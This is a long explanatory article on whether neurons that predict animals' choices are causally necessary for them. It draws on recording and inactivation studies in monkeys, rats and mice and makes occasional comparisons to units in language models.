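A neuron may also predict a choice because other brain areas send it signals about a decision that is already under way. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons* (Zaidel, DeAngelis and Angelaki, 2017) points out that such feedback can make a neuron look as if it responds to the stimulus. If a neuron receives only a signal that the monkey is about to answer "right", it will also seem to prefer rightward headings, because a trained animal's choices usually follow the stimulus. Its choice probability will then automatically be above 0.5, because the choice signal also determined its apparent preference.

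Zaidel and colleagues separated the two signals in recordings from two areas of monkey cortex that respond to heading, the dorsal medial superior temporal area (MSTd) and the ventral intraparietal area (VIP). They modelled each neuron's firing rate as

firing rate = β_heading × heading + β_choice × choice + constant,

with choice coded as +1 for right and −1 for left. They then measured how strongly firing was related to choice once heading was accounted for, and to heading once choice was accounted for. Their new recordings covered 307 VIP neurons and 182 MSTd neurons in two monkeys, and they also analysed older data. Choice signals were more common in VIP, and heading signals were more common in MSTd. Some VIP neurons fired more for leftward headings but also more before rightward choices.

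If neurons simply supplied evidence for their preferred headings, their heading and choice signals should have the same sign. Zaidel and colleagues found no significant tendency for the signs to match in seven of the eight combinations of area, type of motion and data set. They concluded that at least some of the choice signals come from feedback. That seems likely, but opposite signs don't prove it, because the 2014 simulation produced choice probabilities below 0.5 without feedback, in neurons whose activity counted against their preferred heading in the readout.

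### Difficulty, arousal and reward history

A third variable can affect both a neuron and performance. If a common cause accounts for the whole relationship and its effects are linear, then

corr(neuron, success) = corr(neuron, cause) × corr(cause, success).

For example, if difficulty has a correlation of 0.9 with both a unit's activation and a model's loss, the activation and the loss will have a correlation of 0.81 even if the unit has no influence on the answer. The common cause would need a correlation of about 0.96 with each to produce the 0.93 that Zhao and colleagues found for their arithmetic units.

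In animal experiments, researchers can rule out stimulus difficulty as an explanation by repeating exactly the same stimulus. This doesn't work for a language model, which normally computes the same activations each time it reads the same text. Researchers have to compare different problems, which differ in difficulty and in other ways. For instance, a last digit that gives away the answer could lower the loss through one part of the network and change a unit's activation through another.

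Arousal varies even when the stimulus is constant. One simple model multiplies each neuron's average response by a factor, or gain, that is shared across the population and changes from trial to trial. Chicharro and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes in gain explained 75% of the variability in how neurons in area MT responded to moving gratings.

A shared gain matters more for predicting success than for predicting a particular choice. Suppose the readout subtracts the activity of neurons that prefer left from that of neurons that prefer right. A higher gain raises both sides equally when the stimulus is ambiguous, so it favours neither answer. But when the stimulus is rightward, a higher gain widens the difference between the two sides, which makes the correct answer more likely if the rest of the noise stays the same. Every neuron that shares the gain will then fire more on correct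 trials, including neurons that the readout doesn't use.

The outcome of earlier trials is another possible common cause, since it can affect both an animal's next choice and its neurons' firing. Lueckmann, Macke and Nienborg (2018), in *Can Serial Dependencies in Choices and Neural Activity Explain Choice Probabilities?*, tested whether carry-over between trials could explain choice probabilities in monkey V2, an early visual area. Both choices and firing depended on earlier trials, but mostly through separate processes. When the researchers removed these effects statistically, choice probabilities stayed largely the same.

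### Headings in VIP and MSTd

VIP and MSTd allow a direct comparison between predicting success and being necessary for it. In the heading task, a monkey sits on a platform in front of a screen. On some trials the platform moves it forward and slightly to the left or right, while on others the platform stays still and moving dots simulate the same motion. The monkey then looks at one of two targets to report "left" or "right". Experimenters measure its threshold, the smallest angle from straight ahead at which it answers reliably. A higher threshold means worse performance.

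Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues analysed recordings from 129 MSTd neurons and 88 VIP neurons. Typical neurons in the two areas were about equally sensitive to heading, but choice correlations were significantly larger in VIP. Under an ideal linear readout, a neuron's choice correlation equals the animal's threshold divided by the neuron's own threshold. On platform trials, choice correlations in MSTd were 1.11 times this prediction (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.54), which is consistent with an ideal readout. Those in VIP were 2.37 times the prediction (1.97 to 3.08), which is too large for an ideal readout.

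VIP neurons have larger choice correlations than MSTd neurons, but silencing MSTd impairs heading judgments more. In *Causal links between dorsal medial superior temporal area neurons and multisensory heading*, Gu, DeAngelis and Angelaki (2012) inactivated MSTd with muscimol, a drug that silences neurons for hours. They ran 27 experiments in three monkeys, with two injections in each hemisphere. Thresholds roughly tripled when the monkeys relied on vision. When they relied on the platform's motion, thresholds rose by 11% just after the injections and by 19% twelve hours later. Performance had recovered by 36 hours, and injections of salt water didn't raise thresholds. In a separate study with a nearly identical protocol, inactivating VIP caused no significant change with either kind of motion. In areas MT and LIP (the lateral intraparietal area), there is a similar mismatch between how well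 neurons predict choices and whether the task depends on them.

The VIP recordings and inactivations came from different monkeys, so Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues injected muscimol in another monkey, at VIP sites where they had already found neurons with high choice correlations, and got similar results. The drug may also have missed too much of the area. In MSTd, a single injection had no significant effect in four experiments, so a small injection can make a necessary area look unnecessary. However, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2021) report in *Dynamics of Heading and Choice-Related Signals in the Parieto-Insular Vestibular Cortex* that performance also survived large injections into VIP in both hemispheres.

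Activity in VIP can still influence decisions. In *Parietal Area VIP Causally Influences Heading Perception during Pursuit Eye Movements*, Zhang and Britten (2011) found that electrically stimulating VIP systematically shifted monkeys' heading judgments. Stimulation may introduce a signal that VIP doesn't normally supply, but the result makes it harder to dismiss a role for VIP from the inactivation experiments alone.

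Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues found two readouts that could explain the data. Both treat the animal's estimate as a weighted average of one estimate from MSTd and one from VIP. In the first, the brain gives VIP too much weight. The noise variances they inferred for platform trials were 15 for the MSTd estimate and 45 for the VIP estimate, with no correlation between the two. The inferred weights were about 0.44 for MSTd and 0.56 for VIP, although VIP's estimate is much noisier. The variance of the combined estimate is then

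0.44² × 15 + 0.56² × 45 ≈ 17.

In this account, the variance is 45 if MSTd is silent, but 15 if VIP is silent and the brain relies fully on MSTd. Inactivating VIP therefore hardly changes performance, even though VIP contributes more than half of the normal estimate.

In the second readout, MSTd has about 14 times the weight of VIP. VIP neurons then predict choices mainly because they share noise with MSTd, much like neuron 2 when w = (1, 0). Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues consider the second readout more likely. With 1,000 neurons, it would use about 80% of the available information about heading, compared with less than 1% for the first.

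Further experiments that inactivate VIP could show whether it has too much weight or very little. If it has too much, partially inactivating it should improve performance, and fully inactivating it should roughly double the choice correlations in MSTd. If it has very little, neither performance nor the choice correlations should change much.

Feedback is a third possibility. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues argue against its simplest form, in which a copy of the decision accounts for both a neuron's apparent response to heading and its choice correlation. If that were so, choice correlations would match the ideal prediction, but in VIP they were about twice as large. Zaidel and colleagues' results suggest how a more complicated form might fit. If a neuron's heading and choice signals oppose each other, the neuron can look insensitive to heading, which lowers the predicted choice correlation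 while the measured one stays high.

The two-area models are also incomplete, since both predict a larger deficit after MSTd inactivation than the monkeys showed. The inactivation may have been only partial, or other areas may contribute to heading judgments. One candidate is the parieto-insular vestibular cortex. Chen and colleagues reported that inactivating it impairs heading judgments based on the sense of balance.

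### Choice signals that remain after spikes stop

Choice signals in a single brain area can also have more than one origin. Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, tried to separate them using local field potentials, slow changes in voltage that reflect the combined activity of many cells near an electrode. Much of this voltage comes from signals arriving at the cells, so it can continue after the cells stop firing. Any choice signal that remains then can't come from the local neurons' spikes.

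Hou and colleagues recorded from MT while two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and from V4, a visual area that responds to form, while two others matched circular or radial patterns. In each of 14 sessions, the monkeys did the task before and after an injection of muscimol at the recording site. The drug stopped all detectable spikes there and made the monkeys less accurate. Field potentials continued, but their power in response to the stimulus fell by an average of 76%.

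Hou and colleagues calculated choice probabilities from the power in different frequency bands between 50 and 250 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared. In the high-gamma band (70 to 150 cycles per second), the average choice probability fell from 0.509 to 0.499 in MT and from 0.532 to 0.503 in V4. In the low-gamma band (30 to 70 cycles per second), the average went from 0.517 to 0.518 in MT and from 0.535 to 0.524 in V4, and neither change was significant. The table gives the figures for each monkey.

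| Monkey | Area | High-gamma, before | High-gamma, after | Low-gamma, before | Low-gamma, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | MT | 0.511 | 0.502 | 0.532 | 0.535 |
| C | MT | 0.507 | 0.496 | 0.502 | 0.501 |
| L | V4 | 0.523 | 0.501 | 0.506 | 0.509 |
| A | V4 | 0.542 | 0.504 | 0.565 | 0.538 |

Hou and colleagues interpret the high-gamma signal as a contribution to the decision and the low-gamma signal as non-causal. The loss of the high-gamma signal is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because high-gamma power closely follows local spiking. A choice signal in this band would disappear along with the spikes whether or not later areas used them. In the two-neuron example, silencing neuron 2 would abolish its choice correlation of 0.8 even when its weight is zero. The monkeys' lower accuracy shows that the silenced tissue mattered for the task, but it doesn't show that the high-gamma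 choice signal did.

The low-gamma result is more informative, because something other than local spikes must be maintaining the signal. The source could be feedback from areas involved in the decision, or noise shared with other visual areas. Hou and colleagues note that feedback can help bring about a decision, so the signal could still be relevant to behaviour. The result also comes mainly from one monkey in each area, because monkeys C and L had low-gamma choice probabilities close to 0.5 both before and after the injection.

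In the alpha-beta band (5 to 30 cycles per second), choice signals during the stimulus varied between monkeys. In three of the four monkeys, choice probabilities in this band before the stimulus were higher after unrewarded trials than after rewarded ones. Unlike the V2 results, this suggests that recent rewards account for part of the signal.

The results are also probably less certain than the reported p-values suggest. Only six of the 14 sessions involved V4, and the test that Hou and colleagues used can't give a p-value below about 0.03 with six independent measurements. They report values below 0.001, so they must have counted several measurements from each session as independent.

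A bigger concern is that Hou and colleagues normalized the data separately for each of the two choices, subtracting the median power and dividing by the spread to keep extreme values from distorting the results. A choice probability normally measures whether activity is higher before one choice than before the other, and subtracting a separate median for each choice would remove most of that difference. The resulting choice probabilities, some only 0.01 from chance, may mostly reflect differences in the shapes of the two distributions.

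## Inactivating brain areas whose neurons predict decisions

Monkeys seem able to do without VIP and at least one other area, even though neurons in these areas predict their choices. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) found a larger mismatch between MT, the motion area, and LIP, whose neurons fire as a monkey prepares to move its eyes. They recorded from both areas and silenced each in turn in the same two monkeys.

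### Silencing MT and LIP

The monkeys did a motion-discrimination task. On each trial, a monkey looked at a point in the middle of a screen while two targets appeared, followed by a patch of 19 small striped elements. For about a second, some of the elements drifted in one of two opposite directions while the others flickered. The monkey had to judge the overall direction and report it by looking at one of the targets once the central point disappeared. The task was harder when fewer elements drifted.

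MT neurons respond to motion in a particular part of the visual field, so Katz and colleagues put the moving patch there. For LIP neurons, which respond when a monkey is about to look at a particular place, they put one of the targets in that place. During the motion, LIP neurons' firing gradually rose or fell depending on the direction, and it changed faster when the motion was stronger. Neurons that add up evidence over time should behave this way, and many neuroscientists had concluded that LIP takes part in this evidence accumulation.

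The average choice probability was 0.54 for 90 MT neurons and 0.70 for 96 LIP neurons. These figures are not quite comparable because, according to the paper's methods, the MT figure comes from spikes during the motion, while the LIP figure comes from a 400-millisecond window that ended just before the eye movement. By then the motion had usually stopped, and the monkey may already have decided.

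Katz and colleagues silenced each area with muscimol, which activates the receptors for GABA, the brain's main inhibitory chemical. The drug spares nerve fibres passing through the area, so other areas can still communicate along them. The researchers injected an average of 7.4 microlitres at the sites where they had found the most task-related neurons. Electrodes at least a millimetre away usually stopped detecting activity within 15 minutes, and they estimated that the silent region extended at least 2.5 millimetres in every direction.

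They then fitted the monkeys' answers with a logistic curve:

Pr(choosing the opposite side) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − α))).

"Opposite" means opposite the hemisphere under study. The motion strength x is positive when the motion favours the opposite side and negative when it favours the same side as the hemisphere. The slope β measures sensitivity, or how strongly the answers depend on the motion, and α measures bias towards one answer.

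Inactivating MT reduced sensitivity by 68.5% over six sessions. In three of them, the researchers moved the patch to an unaffected part of the visual field and performance recovered, so the drug had not simply made the monkeys drowsy. Over 21 sessions, inactivating LIP hardly changed the bias and reduced sensitivity by 3.7%, which was not significant (p = 0.16).

A rough calculation from the reported average and t statistic gives a 95% confidence interval for the effect of LIP inactivation that runs from a 9% loss of sensitivity to a 2% gain. The silenced part of LIP was therefore not necessary for this task if "necessary" means that inactivation reduces sensitivity by at least 10%, but it may have been necessary if the threshold is 5%.

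Katz and colleagues also checked that the drug could affect behaviour. In a free-choice task, two targets flashed briefly and the monkey could look at the remembered position of either one. After LIP inactivation, monkeys chose the side opposite the inactivated LIP about 9% less often, and their eye movements to that side landed 0.36 degrees further from the target. The drug clearly affected behaviour, but a free choice has no right answer, so a small disruption might be enough to change it. The control therefore doesn't show that the drug silenced enough of LIP to affect a decision based on evidence.

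Other neurons might have taken over so quickly that performance never dropped. Katz and colleagues looked for signs of such compensation in several ways:

- They tracked accuracy and bias through each session with a running average of 40 trials, and in 13 sessions they also tested the monkeys while the drug was going in.
- They compared earlier sessions with later ones.
- In six extra sessions, they put both targets on the side opposite the silenced LIP, so that the other hemisphere could contribute less.

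None of these checks produced clear evidence of compensation. Katz and colleagues concluded that LIP's decision signals do not appear critical for this kind of decision, but allowed that LIP might contribute alongside other areas that make it dispensable.

### Larger injections and a bias that faded

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, suspected that earlier injections had missed too many of the relevant neurons. They mapped LIP neurons that keep firing while a monkey remembers where to look, and found them across a region 6 to 10 millimetres long and 3 to 7 millimetres deep. They then silenced about 1.5 times as much cortex as Katz and colleagues had.

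Two of their four monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first. Three monkeys received muscimol. In the fourth, the researchers used a virus to make LIP neurons produce an inhibitory receptor, which they could activate by injecting the drug clozapine. In every case they silenced neurons in only one hemisphere.

In the first 100 trials after inactivation, all four monkeys chose the side opposite the silenced hemisphere less often than before. In sessions with a significant early bias, they initially got about 60% of trials right when the evidence favoured that side, compared with 80% to 100% when it favoured the other side. The bias faded and had nearly disappeared by trial 500. It was also weaker in later sessions for the three monkeys that received muscimol. In the fourth monkey, the bias depended strongly on the dose of clozapine,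 which may have hidden any change from session to session.

Electrodes showed that LIP neurons stayed silent throughout each session. At the end of sessions, the researchers offered two of the monkeys a piece of fruit on each side, and both strongly preferred the piece on the same side as the silenced hemisphere. They had compensated in the decision task but still had a general tendency to neglect the opposite side.

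Part of the decline within sessions could be a statistical artefact. The analysis included only sessions with a significant bias in the first 100 trials, and biases selected for being large tend to be smaller when measured again. But chance is unlikely to explain all of the decline, since it was highly significant in three of the four monkeys.

Compensation at this speed can't explain why Katz and colleagues found no effect, because a bias lasting hundreds of trials should have appeared in their 40-trial averages. Jeurissen and colleagues suggest instead that the earlier study's smaller injections had weaker effects and let nearby LIP neurons compensate faster. One of their own sessions fits this idea: they gave a monkey only 8 microlitres of muscimol, close to the average in the earlier study, and saw no effect. However, this was only one session, and it was the monkey's fourth, when the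 bias was already shrinking.

Katz and colleagues had found no relationship between muscimol dose and effect, which they took as a sign that more would make no difference. But they never gave more than 80 micrograms, and a typical session in the later study used about 160.

| | Katz and colleagues | Jeurissen and colleagues (motion task) |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | 19 striped elements | Random dots |
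| Viewing time | 1.05 seconds | 0.1 to 2 seconds |
| Muscimol | 56 micrograms on average | About 160 micrograms in a typical session |
| Main comparison for LIP | Usually a session on another day | Trials before the injection, and control sessions |
| Effect of silencing LIP | No significant change | A bias that faded |

Differences between the tasks could also matter. Jeurissen and colleagues argue that the striped elements were so easy to see that the monkeys may not have needed to add up evidence over time. Katz and colleagues had estimated how much weight the monkeys gave to each of seven successive pulses of motion, and LIP inactivation did not shift that weight towards early or late pulses. But these estimates don't establish whether the monkeys added up evidence, because a monkey that relied on a brief glimpse at a different moment on each trial could produce the same average weights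 as one that added up all seven pulses. Katz and colleagues also found no impairment with moving dots, but they tested this in only two sessions.

Monkeys may be able to compensate even for inactivation of MT, where the effect was so large. Jeurissen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers used light to suppress small groups of MT neurons, and the monkeys compensated within a single trial.

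### Interpreting a bias

Jeurissen and colleagues found mainly a change in bias. The effect on sensitivity varied between monkeys, and they consider it difficult to interpret.

A large bias can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged. Suppose a monkey normally gets 80% of trials right on each side. In the logistic model, a bias that lowers accuracy to 60% on one side raises it to about 91% on the other, so overall accuracy falls only to about 76%. If the threshold were a drop of ten percentage points in overall accuracy, LIP would count as unnecessary even though inactivating it had strongly biased the monkey's choices.

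Silencing LIP in one hemisphere may also be a poor test for a loss of sensitivity, because LIP in the other hemisphere carries evidence for both answers. Silencing it in both hemispheres would be better.

A bias also has explanations that don't involve evidence accumulation. People with parietal damage may neglect one side of space. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* (2018) notes that silencing LIP also makes monkeys avoid one side in free-choice tasks. Those tasks provide no evidence to accumulate. Jeurissen and colleagues compare the effect to a change in how likely or valuable each target seems. Their experiments make a good case that monkeys' choices normally depend on LIP, but not that LIP is where the brain adds up the evidence.

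LIP's role may also depend on what the silenced neurons respond to in a given task. Katz and colleagues had put a target, not the motion, in the part of the visual field that the silenced neurons represent, and they noted that the reverse arrangement was still untested. Later inactivation work points to a role in processing the stimulus. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions* (2025) describes experiments by Freedman and colleagues in which LIP was causally involved in evaluating task-relevant stimuli. *Nonlinear feedback modulation contributes to the optimization of flexible decision-making* (2025) cites an inactivation study in which LIP mattered more for evaluating the stimulus than for selecting an action.

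A more recent task could help separate these roles. In *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* (2026), researchers recorded from 3,566 LIP neurons while two monkeys judged moving dots. A monkey first looked at a neutral target to report that it had decided, and only later at another target to report the direction. Silencing LIP during this task could show whether the monkeys need it for deciding when to stop, for judging the direction, or for neither.

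Inactivation can also change how long an animal deliberates. Stine, Trautmann and colleagues (2023), in *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, studied the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that receives signals from LIP and helps to control eye movements. Averaged over trials, activity in the two areas looked similar. On single trials, LIP activity drifted up and down as if tracking noisy evidence, while the colliculus produced sudden bursts that usually ended the decision.

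When Stine and colleagues used a drug to silence part of the colliculus on one side, the monkeys chose the affected target less often and took about 0.18 seconds longer when they did. Slower eye movements accounted for only about 0.05 seconds of the delay. Sensitivity increased, apparently because the monkeys waited for more evidence. A study that looked only for a drop in sensitivity would have missed the colliculus's role in ending decisions. The inactivation also raised LIP firing just before the decision by about 28%, so silencing one area can change activity in another that the drug never reached.

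### A hidden contribution in rats

Experiments on rats have produced a similar mismatch in posterior parietal cortex (PPC), the larger region that includes LIP in monkeys. In the "Poisson clicks" task, a rat holds its nose in a central port while speakers on its left and right play irregular clicks. It then pokes its nose into the port on the side with more clicks.

Hanks, Kopec and colleagues (2015), in *Distinct relationships of parietal and prefrontal cortices to evidence accumulation*, recorded from PPC and the frontal orienting fields (FOF), a frontal region involved in turning towards a target. Average activity rose in both regions as evidence accumulated. On closer analysis, PPC neurons tracked how far one side was ahead, while FOF neurons mostly signalled which side was ahead.

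Erlich, Brunton and colleagues (2015), in *Distinct effects of prefrontal and parietal cortex inactivations*, found that rats hardly needed the posterior parietal cortex (PPC) for a task that requires accumulating evidence, although recordings suggest it is a better candidate for that role than the frontal orienting fields (FOF). They injected muscimol into one hemisphere at a time and measured the resulting bias, which is the difference in accuracy between trials favouring each side. The bias averaged 52 percentage points for FOF and a non-significant 4.2 for PPC. Silencing PPC on both sides lowered accuracy by only 3.6%, and even very high doses on one side had little effect.

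In the first group of rats, most of the small bias from inactivating PPC came from the first injection, much as the first sessions had the largest effects in Jeurissen and colleagues' monkeys. Erlich and colleagues wondered whether the rats were adapting quickly, so they tested a second group and then a third. They found no bias in either group, even on the first day, and concluded that the original effect was probably due to chance.

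Silencing PPC did bias choices in other conditions. On trials without clicks, where the rats could choose either side for a reward, silencing PPC on one side produced a 26% bias. When Erlich and colleagues silenced FOF on both sides and PPC on one, the rats showed a 15.1% bias even on trials with clicks. They suggest that PPC has a weak influence on choices, which stronger signals from FOF normally override.

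This experiment shows that an area's contribution can stay hidden until a second area is silenced. But PPC's influence may not have grown to compensate for the loss of FOF. Silencing FOF made the rats less accurate, and a push of the same strength has a bigger effect on an uncertain decision. In a logistic model, a push that lowers accuracy from 90% to 85% would lower it from 60% to about 49%.

Other parts of the rat brain do matter for the clicks task. *Causal contribution and dynamical encoding in the striatum during evidence accumulation* (2018) reports that rats need the front part of the dorsal striatum, a region deep in the brain, to perform it normally. The effect of silencing FOF depends on timing. Hanks and colleagues used light to silence FOF on one side for half a second. Doing so during the second half of a one-second stimulus produced a bias of 10.6%, but doing so during the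 first half had no significant effect. In another group of rats, silencing FOF for the last quarter of a second produced a bias, but silencing it a quarter of a second earlier did not. An experimenter who tested only the early period might have concluded that rats don't need FOF for this task.

The PPC result may not extend beyond this task either. In *Multiple timescales of sensory-evidence accumulation across the dorsal cortex* (2022), mice had to judge whether more towers had appeared on their left or right. Silencing several areas, including PPC, reduced the influence of the evidence on their choices. PPC could have mattered more in that study because the animals were mice instead of rats, or because the evidence was visual instead of auditory.

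### Comparing recordings with inactivation across the mouse cortex

Studies of one or two brain areas don't show how often recordings mislead researchers about which areas a decision depends on. Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues (2021) came closer to an answer in *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex* by comparing maps of activity across the upper surface of the cortex with maps of the effects of inactivation.

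Their mice did a version of the wheel-turning task in which striped patterns could appear on both sides at once, and the mice had to centre the one with higher contrast. If no pattern appeared, they had to hold the wheel still. Signals about the patterns were concentrated in visual cortex and a frontal area called secondary motor cortex. Signals that the mouse was about to move were much more widespread, and were strongest in primary motor and somatosensory cortex. Before the mouse moved, very few cortical neurons predicted which way it would turn the wheel.

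Zatka-Haas and colleagues then used a laser to silence 52 sites, one at a time, by activating inhibitory neurons. When the two patterns had equal contrast, silencing visual cortex on one side made mice 35% less likely to choose the pattern on the opposite side, and silencing secondary motor cortex made them 22% less likely to do so. Silencing primary motor or somatosensory cortex did not make mice less likely to move, although silencing primary motor cortex slowed the wheel somewhat. Across the cortex, silencing a site biased choices more when activity there better distinguished the stimulus. However, how well a site's activity predicted movement did not indicate whether silencing it would stop the mouse from moving.

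The computer chose a site at random on each trial, so the mice had no long run of trials in which to adapt to the loss of one area, as they would in a muscimol experiment. But other areas could have compensated within a trial, and Zatka-Haas and colleagues point out that a distributed movement signal might persist when any one site is inactivated.

They also built a model that predicted each choice from a weighted sum of activity in visual and secondary motor cortex. They fitted the weights using only recordings, then simulated inactivation by setting an area's activity to zero. The model correctly predicted that silencing visual cortex would cause more turns in the wrong direction, whereas silencing secondary motor cortex would mainly make mice miss the stimulus. This result is stronger evidence than a correlation between two maps. However, the researchers had chosen these two areas because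 inactivation had already shown they mattered, so the model predicted the kinds of errors but not which areas were necessary.

### Training history

Two animals can perform the same task equally well but need different parts of the cortex to do it. In *Cognitive experience alters cortical involvement in goal-directed navigation*, Arlt, Barroso-Luque and colleagues (2022) trained mice to run through a virtual Y-shaped maze. To get a reward, the mice had to turn left or right depending on whether the bars on the walls were horizontal or vertical.

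One group learned only this simple task. A second group first learned a version in which the bars disappeared partway through the maze, and a third first learned one in which the bars' meaning switched every so often. The second and third groups then moved to the simple task, where they did as well as the first group. In all three groups, Arlt and colleagues used light to silence PPC or retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, on some trials. The table gives the percentage of correct choices on the simple task, where guessing would give 50%.

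| Earlier training | PPC silent | Retrosplenial cortex silent |
|---|---|---|
| Simple task only | 90 | 77 |
| Disappearing bars | 67 | 62 |
| Switching rule | 67 | 61 |

The effect of silencing PPC was still larger in the experienced mice two weeks after they had moved to the simple task. But when mice only had to run towards a visible target, silencing either area caused a similarly small drop regardless of their training. Each group had only four or five mice, but the differences were large.

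Neurons in PPC and retrosplenial cortex also distinguished better between the two kinds of trial in mice that had learned the switching rule, even after those mice had moved to the simple task. In this case, training made the neurons more selective and the two areas more necessary for the task.

Further training can make a brain area less or more important for a task. Arlt and colleagues describe earlier work in which monkeys needed area MT for coarse judgments of depth only if they had never trained on fine ones. In another experiment, monkeys came to need MT to judge the motion of striped patterns after practising with moving dots.

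Differences in training could therefore contribute to the disagreement over LIP. Two of Jeurissen and colleagues' monkeys had already taken part in experiments that suppressed or stimulated neurons in MT, and a third had received muscimol in LIP before learning its decision task. Nobody knows whether this experience affected how much the monkeys relied on LIP.

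## Lesions, silencing and learned motor skills

An animal can also need a brain area to learn a skill but not to perform it after training. In *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing* (2015), Kawai, Markman and colleagues destroyed the motor cortex, which helps control movement, in rats that had learned a skill and in rats that hadn't. According to Harvard Gazette's *Creatures of habit* (2015), Bence Ölveczky, whose laboratory did the work, had assumed, like nearly all other scientists, that learned movements originate in the motor cortex.

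### A lever-press skill that survives lesions

The rats earned water by pressing a lever twice, usually with a target of 700 milliseconds between presses. The task required precise timing but no dexterity. *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum* (Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky, 2022), which used the same task, describes how each rat develops its own routine over about a month of training. The routine includes extra movements that fill the gap between presses, and it varies little from trial to trial.

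On their first day back at the task after the lesions, trained rats performed their individual routines as before. They had not relearned the skill through practice, unlike the monkeys whose bias faded over hundreds of trials after LIP inactivation. But rats that lost their motor cortex before training could not learn the routine. This comparison included 15 intact rats and 11 with lesions, according to slides from a talk by Ölveczky (2015).

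An experimenter who lesioned only trained rats might have missed the motor cortex's role in learning this skill. Kawai and colleagues suggest that the motor cortex "tutors" deeper brain circuits during learning, and that those circuits can then carry out the skill alone.

### Inputs to the striatum

Wolff and colleagues looked for these deeper circuits in the dorsolateral striatum, a region that trained rats need to perform the lever-press routine. It receives signals from the motor cortex and from the thalamus, which relays information between many parts of the brain.

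Wolff and colleagues used two viruses to silence only the motor cortex neurons that project to the striatum. They injected the first into the striatum, where it entered the ends of incoming nerve fibres, travelled back to the cell bodies and made them produce an enzyme. They injected the second into the motor cortex. It carried the gene for part of the tetanus toxin, which stops a neuron from releasing its chemical signals, but only cells with the enzyme could use the gene.

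Rats that received control injections needed an average of 18,620 trials to learn the task, which meant producing intervals that averaged within 10% of 700 milliseconds and varied little. None of the rats with silenced motor cortex neurons learned it within 30,000 trials, and some still hadn't after 60,000. In rats that already had the skill, silencing the same kind of neurons caused no lasting loss.

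The viruses silenced only about half of the intended motor cortex neurons, which would normally make a null result hard to interpret. But the same procedure prevented untrained rats from learning, so it was strong enough to have an effect. Rats had also kept the skill after Kawai and colleagues' broader lesions.

When Wolff and colleagues silenced thalamic neurons that project to the striatum, trained rats lost the skill. They kept pressing the lever but no longer produced the 700-millisecond interval. Videos showed that simple, repeated presses had replaced their individual routines. These presses looked much the same in every rat and resembled those of beginners. The rats did not regain the skill with extended training.

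The rats could still move and wanted water, so the deficit was fairly specific to the learned routine. It is less clear what the thalamic neurons contribute to that routine. Most neurons in the striatum are inhibitory, so the region needs excitation from elsewhere. The thalamus might supply information about which movement comes next, or it might only keep the striatum active enough to work.

Wolff and colleagues found some evidence that excitatory inputs to the striatum do more than keep it active. They injected trained rats with ZIP, a peptide that appears to reverse the strengthening of excitatory synapses. Injections into the dorsolateral striatum erased the skill, while injections into the motor cortex did not. The rats relearned the task in about 24,700 trials on average, so the striatum still worked. The memory therefore seems to lie at least partly in excitatory synapses there, although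 the experiment doesn't show whether those synapses come from the thalamus. The silenced thalamic neurons also have branches that reach the cortex, and losing those branches may have contributed to the deficit.

### A learned reach that stops when the cortex is silent

In *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement*, Guo, Graves and colleagues (2015) found that a different skill depended heavily on the cortex. They trained mice to reach for a food pellet after a sound, grab it and bring it to the mouth. They used light to silence one part of the cortex at a time. They did this on fewer than 20% of trials so that the mice had little opportunity to adapt.

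When light silenced the sensorimotor cortex opposite the reaching arm, mice began a reach on 35 of 459 trials (8%), compared with 3,675 of 3,692 trials (99.5%) without the light. Silencing the same area in the other hemisphere, the visual cortex or a frontal area had almost no effect. If the light came on partway through a reach, the paw usually froze, which took between 72 and 170 milliseconds in one representative mouse. Grooming, chewing and untrained forelimb movements continued.

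Mice usually reached for the pellet as soon as the light went off. Trained, hungry mice made the reaching movement even when the light went off between trials, with no sound and no pellet. Guo and colleagues concluded that cortical activity is necessary and sufficient for the learned reach. But the sudden return of cortical activity could have triggered a movement pattern stored elsewhere, so this result doesn't establish that the cortex stores the skill.

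### The kind of movement

Reaching for food and pressing a lever may depend on the motor cortex to different degrees. *A robust role for motor cortex* reviews the effects of damage to this area in different species. Humans often have lasting weakness or paralysis. Monkeys recover many movements, including walking and climbing, but have lasting trouble controlling individual fingers. Other mammals often have no lasting deficits.

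Even in rats, though, grasping can be impaired weeks after neurons in the motor cortex have died. Takashima, Biane and Tuszynski (2024), in *Selective plasticity of layer 2/3 inputs onto distal forelimb controlling layer 5*, trained rats to grasp food and then killed some of the neurons in layer 2/3 of the motor cortex. These neurons lie near the surface and send signals to layer 5, some of whose neurons project to the spinal cord. Two weeks later, grasping performance had fallen by 42% in the six treated rats but had not declined in the ten control rats. Walking was not significantly affected.

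The amount of training may also matter. Takashima and colleagues note that movements depend less on the motor cortex later in learning. Their rats had trained for about 15 days, and Guo and colleagues' mice needed about 15 sessions to reach stable performance, compared with about a month for rats learning the lever-press routine. With more practice, the reaching and grasping skills might have come to depend less on the cortex.

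### Off-target effects

The kind of intervention matters too. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) injected muscimol into the motor cortex of five rats that had learned the lever-press task, only on the side opposite the paw each rat used most. An hour and a half later, the rats did much worse and their paw movements lost their usual form. The drug probably affected far less tissue than the lesions that had left the skill intact.

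According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, the researchers discovered the mismatch by chance. An injection accidentally damaged one rat's motor cortex, so they destroyed the area with a toxin. Ten days later, without any practice, the rat could still do the task. Muscimol had severely disrupted the skill in the same rat, even at the lowest dose in the study.

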